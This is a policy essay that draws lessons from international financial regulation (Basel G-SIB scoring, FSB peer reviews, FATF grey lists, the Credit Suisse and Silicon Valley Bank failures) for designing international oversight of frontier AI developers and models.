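| Bank category | Possible AI indicator | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power for training and running models | 3,000 | 100 |
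| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Users outside the home country | 2,500 | 50 |
| Interconnectedness | Use of its models in other companies' products | 3,500 | 30 |
| Substitutability | Use in critical services with no ready replacement | 2,000 | 0 |
| Complexity | Tasks its agents carry out without human approval | 1,500 | 20 |
| **Average** | | **2,500** | **40** |

The score is useful for measuring dependence. By this measure, a quarter of the industry would stop if the large developer's models stopped working. A government could require the large developer to give notice before withdrawing a model and to help critical users switch to another.

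The board could not copy the Basel cutoff of 130. The Committee's sample includes at least the 75 largest banks, so the average bank scores no more than about 133, and the cutoff catches roughly the banks that are larger than average. With ten developers in the sample, the average would be 1,000. The board would have to choose its own cutoff, and companies near it would dispute where it should be.

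Suppose the small developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Its score stays at 40. The G-SIB formula works because a bank's size limits the damage it can do. A small bank owes relatively little, so its creditors cannot lose much. A developer's size sets no such limit, since one user with one copy of the model could cause a catastrophe. And because the scores are based on shares, they would not change if a danger grew equally across the whole industry, for example if every developer's models became ten times better at hacking.

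Supporters of a size-based list can reply that the most dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, which only large developers can afford. That is a good reason to start with the largest companies, but covering only them works for a short time. Open models with comparable abilities follow within months, and a small company can modify one without paying for the original training.

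Data would also be a problem. A bank knows what it owes, but the developer of an open model cannot count the people who run it on their own computers. Many leading Chinese models are open, so Chinese developers would probably score too low on number of users and on use in other products. The list would then contain mostly American developers, and the United States would have good reason to object.

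A better design would keep two lists. The first would use shares to identify developers important enough to need continuity plans, and the second would use tests of each model to identify models that need safeguards against misuse or loss of control. A small developer could then have a model on the second list without being on the first. The Basel text already lets supervisors add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but they should do so rarely and may consider only the effect of the bank's failure. An AI body would have to make additions routinely, because a new model can suddenly change which developers or models belong on the lists.

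The rules on burden of proof would transfer well. A home government would need stronger evidence to get its own developer's model off the list than to get it on, and the reverse would hold for a foreign government. This would not stop a powerful member from blocking a decision. But if the board published the test results first, as the Basel Committee publishes its indicators, other governments could see that the member had overridden the results and act in their own markets.

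### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed threshold instead of shares. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

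Developers can estimate this figure before they start training. For a common type of model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations with 20 trillion tokens, which is above the threshold, and about 0.9 × 10²⁵ with 15 trillion, which is below it. Yet the two resulting models might be almost equally capable.

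A fixed threshold has clear advantages over shares. It doesn't depend on what other developers do, so it keeps working when the whole industry grows. It applies to a small company with one large model. It also lets regulators learn about a model before release, when there are no user numbers yet.

But the threshold goes out of date in two ways. Suppose better methods halve the training compute needed for some dangerous ability every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years and then drop below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many ordinary models above it. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, and a model can often solve harder problems when it has more time.

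The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including how many businesses use it, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Compute is therefore a first filter that regulators can adjust with judgment, much like the G-SIB score.

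California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it brings back the problem of the small developer with a dangerous model. An AI board could help by agreeing on one compute threshold above which every developer, whatever its revenue, must notify its government and run a short set of tests, whose results would determine the heavier duties.

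### Keeping a rule current

The parts of bank standards change at different speeds. The Basel Committee publishes new sample totals every year but revises the formula much less often. Under the version of the G-SIB chapter in force from 2021, the Committee was to hold a review every three years and use the next one to look for a way to remove the cap on substitutability. The Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2023), which takes effect in January 2027, includes a change to this review process published in November 2021. National laws that require banks to hold the capital change least often.

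An AI standard could follow this pattern with more frequent updates. Legislators would write the basic duty into law, such as requiring developers to test frontier models before release. The board would decide every year what counts as a frontier model, and a technical committee would replace outdated tests every few months. California's law similarly provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting in 2027. According to DIGIT, the FSB has promised to update its sound practices on AI, but without a set date, the update is easier to postpone.

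A review date is safer than an expiry date, because under consensus a single government could block the renewal of a standard that lapsed automatically. But if the old standard stays in force until members agree on a new one, an outdated test could survive for years, and developers could cite a pass as proof that their models were safe. The board could require its technical committee to publish, at each review and without needing members' agreement, a list of the dangerous models that the current tests had missed.

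## Getting states to comply without binding law

A government can accept a standard in the Plenary, fail to write it into its own law, and face no legal penalty. The FSB and its sister bodies therefore check whether governments comply and publish much of what they find. The table lists their main tools, from mildest to harshest.

| Tool | Who assesses | Against what | What the public sees | What follows |
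|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB peer review | Officials of other members | Agreed standards and earlier IMF advice | A report with recommendations | Questions from colleagues |
| Financial Sector Assessment Program | IMF and World Bank staff | International standards, plus tests of how banks would cope with a shock | A report, if the government agrees | Advice |
| Basel consistency assessment | Experts from Basel Committee members | The text of Basel III | A grade and a list of deviations | Pressure to close the gaps |
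| FSB list of non-cooperative jurisdictions | An FSB expert group | Selected rules on sharing information | Names | A warning to financial firms |
| FATF lists | Outside evaluators, then all FATF members | 40 Recommendations and the results achieved | A full report, and the names of countries with serious weaknesses | Wary banks and, for the worst cases, official countermeasures |

### Promises and peer reviews

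Under Article 6 of the FSB's Charter, member jurisdictions commit to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, implement international standards, undergo periodic peer reviews and take part in monitoring. These commitments apply to the whole jurisdiction, so they cover laws that only its parliament can change. The FSB has to report periodically on how well members keep the commitments.

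The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation runs the FSB's peer reviews. A thematic review covers one subject in all member countries, and the first, in 2010, was on bankers' pay. A country review covers a few subjects in one country, often a few years after the IMF has given advice on them. Officials from other members send questions, study the answers and draft a report. The committee discusses the draft, and the FSB publishes the final version.

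The reviewers have reason to be gentle because their own countries will be reviewed too. Under the consensus rule, a country could in principle object to the report on itself. The Financial Stability Board also says it "fully respects the independence of jurisdictions" in deciding when and how to implement what they have agreed.

Peers do have one advantage over outside critics in that they know the usual excuses. A supervisor who has struggled to get a bank rule through parliament can judge whether a colleague's explanation for a delay is plausible. The peer review report can also help officials who want to comply but cannot persuade their minister. It has little effect on a government that has decided not to comply.

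### Outside assessments and grades

The IMF and the World Bank have run the Financial Sector Assessment Program since 1999. Their staff visit a country, question its supervisors, compare its rules with international standards and estimate how its banks would cope with a severe recession. Before the crisis a government could refuse an assessment, as the United States did. In 2010 FSB members promised to undergo one every five years, and the IMF made the stability part compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with important financial sectors. The United States completed its first assessment that year and China the year after. Governments can still prevent the publication of their assessments.

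Peer pressure in finance probably had its clearest success when two powerful countries opened their financial systems to outside assessors, although the financial crisis was also a major reason they did so. The five-year assessment cycle would be far too slow for AI.

The Basel Committee began its own assessment program in 2012. According to the Financial Stability Board, one part tracks whether countries have adopted each Basel III rule on time. The other compares their rules with the Basel text and estimates how much any differences matter. The Committee then grades each country as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

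A grade is harder to explain away than a paragraph of recommendations, but a powerful member can accept a bad grade without changing its rules. In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant, partly because EU law exempted many of its banks' derivatives from the capital requirement for one type of risk. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks continued to operate around the world.

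### Naming countries that would not talk

In March 2010 the FSB launched an initiative to get all countries to follow standards on cooperation between supervisors. FSB (2010) said from the start that this would include identifying "non-cooperative jurisdictions". The FSB chose about 60 jurisdictions to evaluate, including all its members and the most financially important non-members.

According to the FSB's *Initiative on Cooperation and Information Exchange* page, FSB experts reviewed the IMF and World Bank's detailed assessments of a country, looking only at the principles that concern cooperation or the powers a supervisor needs to cooperate. They also checked whether the country had signed IOSCO's agreement on sharing information. If the results were poor, specialists in banking, insurance and securities began a confidential dialogue with the government. The FSB could offer technical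 help or encourage closer supervision of the country's firms abroad.

The FSB published its first list of names in November 2011. Only Venezuela and the former government of Libya were listed as non-cooperative, according to MLex's *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2011). A year later, 44 of 61 jurisdictions met the standards well enough, according to an FSB statement carried by Mondo Visione. In June 2014 the FSB advised financial firms to be cautious in doing business in Venezuela. By that December, 46 of 60 jurisdictions met the standards well enough, another 13 were taking the steps the FSB had recommended, and only Venezuela was still listed as non-cooperative.

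Venezuela was on the list because it would not talk to the FSB. The other 13 also fell short of the standards but avoided the label by engaging. The threat therefore seems to have persuaded countries to talk to the FSB. There is less evidence that it improved supervision, since the number of countries meeting the standards rose by only two in the last two years.

An AI board could use a list like this for a basic duty, such as answering another government's warning about a dangerous incident. Even a poor country could do this, and members could easily agree on whether it had.

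### How the FATF lists work

The FATF began in 1989 as a group of governments trying to stop drug traffickers from using banks. Its standards, the 40 Recommendations, now also cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. They are no more binding than the FSB's, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to the FATF or to one of its regional counterparts. Countries go through the following process:

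1. Outside experts compare the country's laws with the Recommendations, using a handbook of nearly 200 pages.
2. They visit the country to see whether the laws work, for example whether prosecutors bring money-laundering cases.
3. The country comments on the draft report, FATF members debate it in their plenary, and the FATF publishes it.
4. If the weaknesses are serious, the country gets time to fix them. Iraq's report dates from November 2024, and the FATF did not list the country until June 2026.
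5. A country that still falls short goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. Its government commits to an action plan with deadlines.
6. Once the FATF thinks the plan is substantially complete, assessors visit again, and a successful visit gets the country off the list.

The last two steps can take years. Bulgaria made its commitment in October 2023 and left the list on 30 October 2026, along with Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. At the same meeting, the FATF warned Vietnam about its slow reforms, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

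The FATF's separate black list has three countries. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

In its June statement, *grey list* (2026), FATF says it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to countries on its grey list, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. It asks only that governments and firms take the information into account.

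A bank may go further because of its own costs. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from clients in a small country, and a money-laundering scandal there would bring a $500 million fine. If the listing leads the bank to raise its estimate of the yearly risk of a scandal from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the expected fine rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a year, which is more than the bank earns there. It would then do better to leave or to charge its clients more.

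In this example, the bank's own government imposes the fine. American authorities told financial firms about the October changes and said the firms should consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies. The seemingly spontaneous market reaction therefore depends on binding law in the countries where the big banks are.

### What a listing costs

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the main case that the lists work through banks. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that a public rating can change a government's policy when the organization issuing it is a credible judge and the rated countries compete for capital. She found that listing led banks to move money away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

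To measure the effect on banks, Morse used quarterly BIS data on cross-border bank liabilities from 2010 to 2015. Her model compared countries' liabilities when they were on the list and when they were not, controlling for inflation, growth, debt and other conditions. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in these liabilities.

According to UCLA's description of Morse's 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, foreign banks restrict lending to a listed country, and its own banks then press their government for new laws. Morse found that industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared a listing. If she is right, the lists can succeed where a peer review fails, because they give powerful people inside the country a reason to want reform.

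Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, dispute the effect on banks. In a later version of their analysis, they point out that missing data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 countries to ten, and from 3,288 observations to 656. They dropped the control variables that caused the gaps and could then use 2,680 observations from 47 listed countries and 88 others. The estimated fall shrank to about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no reliable effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

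Their interviews with people who help banks screen customers suggest why. A large bank may consult hundreds of lists, and it can buy detailed profiles of individual clients. A group of 13 global banks has a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions is about the FATF lists.

The statistical results are inconclusive, however. Case-Ruchala and Nance also used a newer method that suits countries listed at different times. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent, which is consistent with both no effect and Morse's 14 percent.

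Other estimates point to real harm from grey-listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds that it cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $20 billion a quarter would lose $260 million to $520 million in inflows. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returns after the country leaves the list. Payment records suggest that grey-listing can also reduce the number of payments a country receives from abroad by up to 10 percent.

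An FATF listing probably does some damage on average, though the size is uncertain and must vary a lot between countries. The evidence that governments fear the lists is stronger. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the lists' power a "rational myth", in which officials reform because they expect a punishment that banks may never deliver. A new AI board could not count on that fear, which the FATF built up over years with the backing of the main financial powers.

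### Laws on paper and uneven burdens

Critics accuse the FATF of encouraging countries to tick boxes, since passing a law is easier than enforcing it. In one set of experiments, researchers wrote to banks around the world posing as customers who should have raised suspicion. Mentioning the FATF's rules while asking to break them made no significant difference to the banks' replies. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant.

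The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results. Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through its new round of evaluations (FATF, 2025), and the FATF has also adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026). It is too early to say whether the new evaluations will be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

Poor countries bear much of the burden. After the October removals, 18 jurisdictions remained on the grey list, among them Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. Haiti has been on it since June 2021 and has missed every deadline in its plan. The FATF recognizes the country's "challenging social, economic and security situation" but has kept it on the list. The FATF urges countries not to disrupt aid or the money that migrants send home, but it cannot make a bank keep an unprofitable client. In 2024 it decided to concentrate on its own members, on rich countries and on countries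 with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and to spare the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk.

No G7 country has ever been on the list. G20 membership is not complete protection, since South Africa stayed on the list until October 2025 and Turkey until 2024. But a bank can drop its clients in Haiti at almost no cost, whereas no international bank could drop its clients in the United States.

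### Who would react to an AI list

Few investors read FSB peer reviews, and hardly any would lose money by ignoring one, whereas a bank that ignores a listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) may. Publicity seems to put pressure on a government when a third party has its own reason to react and can afford to take its business elsewhere. An AI board would need to find a third party in that position.

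Customers would probably put only limited pressure on states to comply, because a rating of a developer's country is a poor guide to a particular AI model. A hospital choosing a model wants to know about the model itself. Banks already prefer detailed information on clients to the FATF's judgment of a whole country, and AI buyers would probably prefer test results. They could still use a country rating to judge whether any authority would order the developer to repair a fault or warn its users, and large companies might pay for that assurance. People using a free chatbot would mostly not care, and users of an open model have no supplier to abandon.

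Insurers would lose money if a model they covered caused damage, so they could charge more when its developer came from a badly supervised country. This would help with ordinary failures but much less with catastrophes, because an insurance policy has a limit. If an insurer's exposure stops at $500 million and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays half of one percent and has little reason to worry about the rest. Governments could require developers to carry much more insurance, as many do for nuclear plants, but insurers might refuse to sell it without a record of past losses.

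Cloud companies and chip makers look more like the big banks. There are few of them, developers cannot easily replace them, and a cloud company could cut off a customer within hours. But a bank leaves a small country because it does little business there, while a frontier developer is one of a cloud company's largest customers. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These companies would rarely act on a bad rating unless a government threatened them with a fine, as governments do with banks.

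Governments can apply more direct pressure by controlling chip exports. The American rule of November 2026 shows how quickly one country can restrict both chips and remote access to them. A group of supplier countries could make exports depend on a satisfactory safety review. This might work well on countries that want large data centers and must import the chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, which got off the FATF's grey list in two years. This approach is much less suitable for China, which already faces export controls for military reasons. Chinese officials would have little to gain from passing a safety review if those controls stayed in place, and every year of restrictions gives China more reason to make its own chips.

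### Certifying countries

States can press others to comply by restricting access to their own markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. To earn a certificate, a country would have to meet international standards for overseeing its civilian AI. Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries.

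In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Each new member would then add its market to those that outsiders could lose access to. Sanctions are often weak because each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others, and this requirement addresses that problem.

The incentive to join depends heavily on the size of the group of certified countries. Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion a year. If certified countries account for 10 percent of its revenue, it loses only $2 billion by staying out, so it will probably stay out. At 30 percent it loses $6 billion and has good reason to press its government to join. The break-even point is 15 percent. The first members would therefore give up useful products before they had much influence,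 so the system would need a few large markets from the start.

Certifying countries would expose company secrets to fewer foreigners, because the international organization would examine regulators and each regulator would examine its own developers. It would also accommodate countries that regulate in different ways, as the Key Attributes do with national rules for failing banks.

The import ban would be hard to apply as written. Engineers use AI to design cars, write software and plan deliveries, and a customs officer cannot tell which model a carmaker used. Members could limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, which would be easier to check but let more through. They would also have to defend the ban under trade rules that restrict discrimination between countries. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out models that armies and intelligence services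 build for themselves.

### What reviewers would have to see

A certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it. Ho and colleagues thought that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The difficulty depends on what the reviewers want to know.

Reviewers could check, without seeing any secrets, whether a country has an authority with the power to stop a release, whether it has ever used that power, and how many engineers it employs. This is close to what an FSB peer review does, and it would expose a regulator that existed only on paper.

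Reviewers need more access to check that the regulator's test results are true. They could choose some results at random and repeat the tests at the developer's offices, where they could query the model but not copy it. If one result in ten is false, repeating 20 tests gives about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false result. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance drops to about 18 percent. Sampling can therefore catch a careless regulator, but it could easily miss the one dangerous model that a government most wanted to hide. Bank reviewers can accept some such misses because one misreported loan will not bring down the financial system.

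The reviewers would also need to know that the model they tested was the one the public uses. A developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files are altered. The reviewers would also need to confirm that the computers serving customers were running those files. Governments do not yet have tools for this that rivals would trust.

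Data centers are even harder to check. Satellite images and electricity use show roughly how large a site is, and sales records show how many chips it could hold, but none of this shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reviewers would need the operator's records to find out, and even then they could not rule out an undisclosed second site. Peer review could therefore confirm that a country supervises the developers it discloses, but ruling out a hidden project would require inspectors with rights of access, as in nuclear arms control.

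Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials into its data centers. Both would more readily accept a team from, say, Singapore and Switzerland to review laws and commercial models, although they would worry about what the team might pass on.

### Whether anyone could press the leader

American law on company ownership shows how far a review can move a powerful state. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for how well its authorities could find out who really owns a company. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, partly to meet international standards, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement, and the FATF did not put the United States on its grey list.

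The review gave American supporters of the law an argument to use in Congress, but nothing outside the country kept the reform in place once the government changed its mind. An AI review would probably work the same way. It could help legislators who already wanted stricter rules, but it would do little if they lost the next election.

Pressure from foreign markets might work better, since American developers want customers abroad and can lobby in Washington for whatever keeps those customers. But a government that banned the best models would put its own companies at a disadvantage. Foreign companies' dependence on such models became obvious when Anthropic shut down two of them in June 2026. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs or withhold chips. The EU might be large enough to take that risk for a narrow rule, such as a required test for help with biological weapons. It is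 hard to imagine any group of importers forcing the United States to slow the development of stronger models.

The same applies to China. Import bans would affect Chinese companies that sell AI services or products abroad but would have little effect on China's open models.

A leading state might instead accept a review in exchange for one of its rival. If the United States and China each feared that the other was cutting corners, each could open some of its testing to outsiders on condition that the other did the same. A country that refused would lose the information it gained from reviews of the other's program, so the arrangement would not need banks or customers to punish a refusal.

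## What was carried out and what it achieved

By 2025 the FSB had spent 15 years pressing its members to keep their promises. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency that year, asked for a review of how well this had worked. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair who had also overseen bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, led the review with four serving members of the FSB's Plenary. The FSB published their interim report in October 2025.

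Quarles's group found that members had gone furthest with the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis, and had delayed or stalled on many later ones. The group relied on existing reports, some of which only collect what governments say about themselves, and did no new checking. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20* page, a second report came out in October 2026 and covers how the FSB could make policy in a way that improves implementation.

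The table summarizes the interim report's findings on the main reforms.

| Reform | Agreed | What members had done |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, first package | 2010 | Adopted most of it, often well after the deadline |
| Basel III, final package | 2017 | Mostly finished the rules on lending, with wider gaps on trading |
| Loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) for the largest banks | 2015 | Issued the requirement in every G-SIB's home country and every key host except Brazil |
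| Derivatives | 2009 | Adopted full rules in the places with the vast majority of trading |
| Money market funds | 2012, revised 2021 | Nearly all adopted the 2012 rules, but only seven had acted on the 2021 proposals by early 2024 |
| Data on loans secured by securities | 2015 | One complied fully, 14 partly and nine not at all |
| Crypto-assets | 2023 | Mostly had rules or plans, but few had finished rules for stablecoins |

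### The last part of Basel III

The 2010 package made banks hold more and better capital. The 2017 package changed how they measure the risks that capital must cover. Large banks may use their own models for this, and a bank gains if its model makes its assets look safe. The 2017 rules therefore include an "output floor". Suppose the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and its own model gives $60 billion. With the floor fully in force, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion.

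Members were supposed to apply the 2017 package from January 2023. Nearly four years later, the three most important Western banking markets are all behind:

- **European Union:** Most of the package has applied since January 2025. The EU postponed the rules on market risk, meaning losses on what a bank holds for trading, to January 2027, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*.
- **United Kingdom:** The government has confirmed a start at the beginning of 2027. It has also finished its market-risk rules but delayed applying them.
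- **United States:** Regulators proposed rules in 2023 but met strong opposition, and by September 2025 they had announced no new timetable.

Several emerging economies had gaps too. Mexico, for example, had not published draft rules for the output floor, and India was still drafting its market-risk rules.

This happened despite formal support. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform. In May 2025 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee unanimously repeated that they expected members to adopt it in full as soon as possible. Officials lose nothing by joining such a statement, but they face opposition from banks at home when they adopt the rule. Declarations from AI summits are therefore poor evidence of what governments will do.

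Counting the countries that adopt a standard can also mislead. The United States is one of 24 jurisdictions, but its delay on the 2017 rules affects a large share of the world's banking. The FSB also reports adoption by market size, which better reflects the effect of such a delay. An AI board should likewise report what share of frontier models its standards cover in practice, because 20 countries without a frontier developer could adopt a testing rule without changing how anyone builds a model.

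### Derivatives, nonbank finance and crypto-assets

Derivatives reform is the FSB's most complete success outside banking. AIG had sold its credit default swaps in private deals, so few people could see how much it owed. In 2009 the G20 agreed that standardized derivatives should go through central counterparties by the end of 2012. A central counterparty is a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and collects collateral from both. The G20 also agreed that all privately negotiated derivatives should be reported to databases.

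They missed the deadline, but the countries without these rules now account for little of the trading. Authorities have made less use of the data. Legal barriers still prevent them from sharing many of the reports with one another, so an authority tracing a future AIG across borders might have to search several databases and might not have access to all of them. The reform has also concentrated risk in the clearing houses. Quarles's group found no source showing how well countries had prepared for the failure of a major clearing house.

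Progress in nonbank finance has been uneven. By September 2024, all but five members had rules to help money market funds pay out withdrawals. Investors use these funds much like bank accounts. The five members without such rules have very little of the market. But only one member fully complies with the FSB's data project on loans secured by securities, ten years after the recommendations. Governments attribute the delay to old computer systems, confidentiality laws and costs that seem too high for a small market.

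The FSB issued recommendations for other investment funds in 2017, found that the funds' design had not changed much, and issued revised recommendations in 2023. It plans to assess whether the revised version works by the end of 2028, 11 years after the first recommendations.

Crypto-assets are a closer comparison for AI because the technology was new, firms could move easily and some regulators had no clear responsibility for it. In January 2024, 93 percent of FSB members said they had rules for crypto-assets or planned to write them, and 62 percent expected to match the FSB's framework by 2025. The October 2025 peer review found much less progress. According to CoinGeek, it covered 37 jurisdictions, including some outside the FSB. Many had yet to act. Few had finished rules for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency, and even finished rules seldom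 matched the framework fully. The FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* page warns that these differences create opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

The crypto result may improve, since two years is a short time to write financial law. Still, it suggests an AI board should expect slower adoption than the FSB achieved with banks, because banks had an established regulator in every member country. Plans reported in a survey deserve little weight until a named authority has the power to carry them out.

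### Whether the largest banks became safer

Officials reached notable policy milestones under the G20's plan for cross-border payments, but customers around the world saw no meaningful improvement, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*.

For the largest banks, the main evidence on results is the FSB's 2021 evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms. The evaluators built an index of each country's progress in setting up a resolution regime, making its important banks easier to wind up, and deciding who would bear the losses. They also examined indicators of risk to the system and of moral hazard, meaning taking more risk because someone else will pay for a failure.

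Market prices can reveal moral hazard. Suppose investors would charge a bank 5 percent interest a year if they expected to bear its losses, but charge 4.5 percent because they expect a rescue. The half-point difference is a hidden subsidy from taxpayers. If it shrinks after a reform, and nothing else has changed, investors have become less confident of a rescue.

The evaluators concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and had brought net benefits to society. They also thought investors found the reforms credible. Progress was greatest in the home countries of G-SIBs. Later, the FSB estimated that every bank subject to the final TLAC requirement in 2022 met it.

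These findings are encouraging but have limits. The FSB was judging its own work. The reforms reached nearly all the giant banks at about the same time, so there was no similar group without them to compare them with, and interest rates and investors' appetite for risk were changing too. Most importantly, no G-SIB had failed since the reforms, so although prices could show what investors believed about resolution, nobody knew whether a government would really use it.

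Governments' own reports are even weaker evidence. By 2022 every member except China and Russia had reported completing the reforms to strengthen supervision. Yet in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States and Credit Suisse failed in Switzerland.

### March 2020

The pandemic was the first large test. In March 2020 investors rushed to hold cash, selling even government bonds and pulling money out of funds. The big banks, which had much more capital than in 2008, mostly coped, but nonbanks did not. Central banks had to intervene on a huge scale to keep markets working.

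An existing US rule probably made the rush worse. It let certain money market funds restrict withdrawals or charge for them once easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the fund. The rule was meant to slow runs, but it gave investors a reason to withdraw before the fund reached that threshold. The FSB's 2021 revised proposals responded partly to such thresholds.

AI regulators could create a similar problem. If they announced that an open model would be withdrawn once a test score passed a threshold, people who wanted the model would download it as the score approached the threshold. A board would do better to act before weights are released, and to test how users respond to a threshold before relying on it.

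### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023 they took out $42 billion. The bank failed the next day, and American authorities guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

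In 2019 the Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules for banks of this size. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Fed's board for the conditions that led to the collapse. Quarles was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when it made the change, which is relevant when reading his review. Supervisors also contributed to the collapse, because they had found serious weaknesses at the bank but were slow to make it fix them.

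The Basel rules are meant for internationally active banks, so a country can exempt a mainly domestic bank without clearly breaking the standard. Silicon Valley Bank was also too small for the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), but its failure still caused a panic. A list of AI developers based on size could likewise miss a small developer capable of causing widespread harm.

The international reforms may still have limited the damage. The interim report credits the parts of Basel III already in force with helping to shield the world's banks from a more severe crisis in 2023. This is plausible, since most large banks came through well, but we can't know how they would have fared that spring under the old rules.

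### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the most important test, because the FSB had designed its resolution standard for this kind of bank. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan, the bank had enough debt to absorb large losses, and foreign authorities had helped prepare. Instead of using the plan, the Swiss government announced a merger with UBS on 19 March 2023. It guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and used emergency powers to back central bank loans, because Swiss law had no ordinary provision for this. The guarantees ended that August at no cost to taxpayers.

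The decision is easy to understand because no country had ever carried out a bail-in on a bank of this size, and any official who chose the resolution plan would have been responsible for its first real trial. Other banks were already under strain that week. A merger was familiar, and a buyer was available.

The FSB nevertheless called the resolution framework credible in its later review. It found that Credit Suisse's loss-absorbing debt, the planning, temporary public funding and cooperation across borders had all helped to limit the damage. Skeptics can answer that if a rich country with a finished plan would not use it on Credit Suisse, no country will use one on a larger bank. The FSB's case is stronger for the preparations than for the plan, because the preparations gave the Swiss a fallback if the merger talks failed, but no one knows whether a bail-in would have worked.

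The merger also left Switzerland with one even larger bank. According to *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025), the biggest banks may already be too large to take on another bank's assets, so a merger may not be possible next time.

Switzerland has since begun a major reform of its regime. Quarles's group praised this but called it "far from ideal" that a country should need a crisis before acting. Progress elsewhere is slower, and the FSB's 2025 report on resolution described it as "evident but uneven", according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. In October 2026, more than three years after the merger, a peer review found that members still had work to do on public funding for banks in resolution.

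A plan to suspend a dangerous AI model could also go unused. Suppose a model used in thousands of hospitals starts to behave dangerously, and the developer offers a quick patch that nobody has had time to test. If no government had ever used the legal power to suspend a model, an official who held that power would be tempted to accept the patch. The drills that test whether hospitals and banks can replace a model would also make suspending it less frightening, especially if authorities ran them across several countries at once.

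### Why adoption slowed

Fading memory of the crisis fits the broad pattern well, since members adopted the 2010 Basel package much more fully than the one the Committee finished in 2017, nine years after Lehman's collapse. The pandemic also distracted governments, as the interim report says, but it cannot be the whole cause because members' progress on derivatives had been lagging since 2018, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report*.

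Fading memory explains the American case less well. Regulators published their proposal for the final Basel package within five months of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, when the danger of weak banks was still fresh in people's minds. Large banks campaigned against it and even ran television advertisements. In September 2024 the Fed official in charge said he would roughly halve the planned increase in capital for the largest banks. After the presidential election two months later, Quarles's group expected the new administration to change the proposal again. Industry pressure had therefore weakened the proposal before the change of government stalled it.

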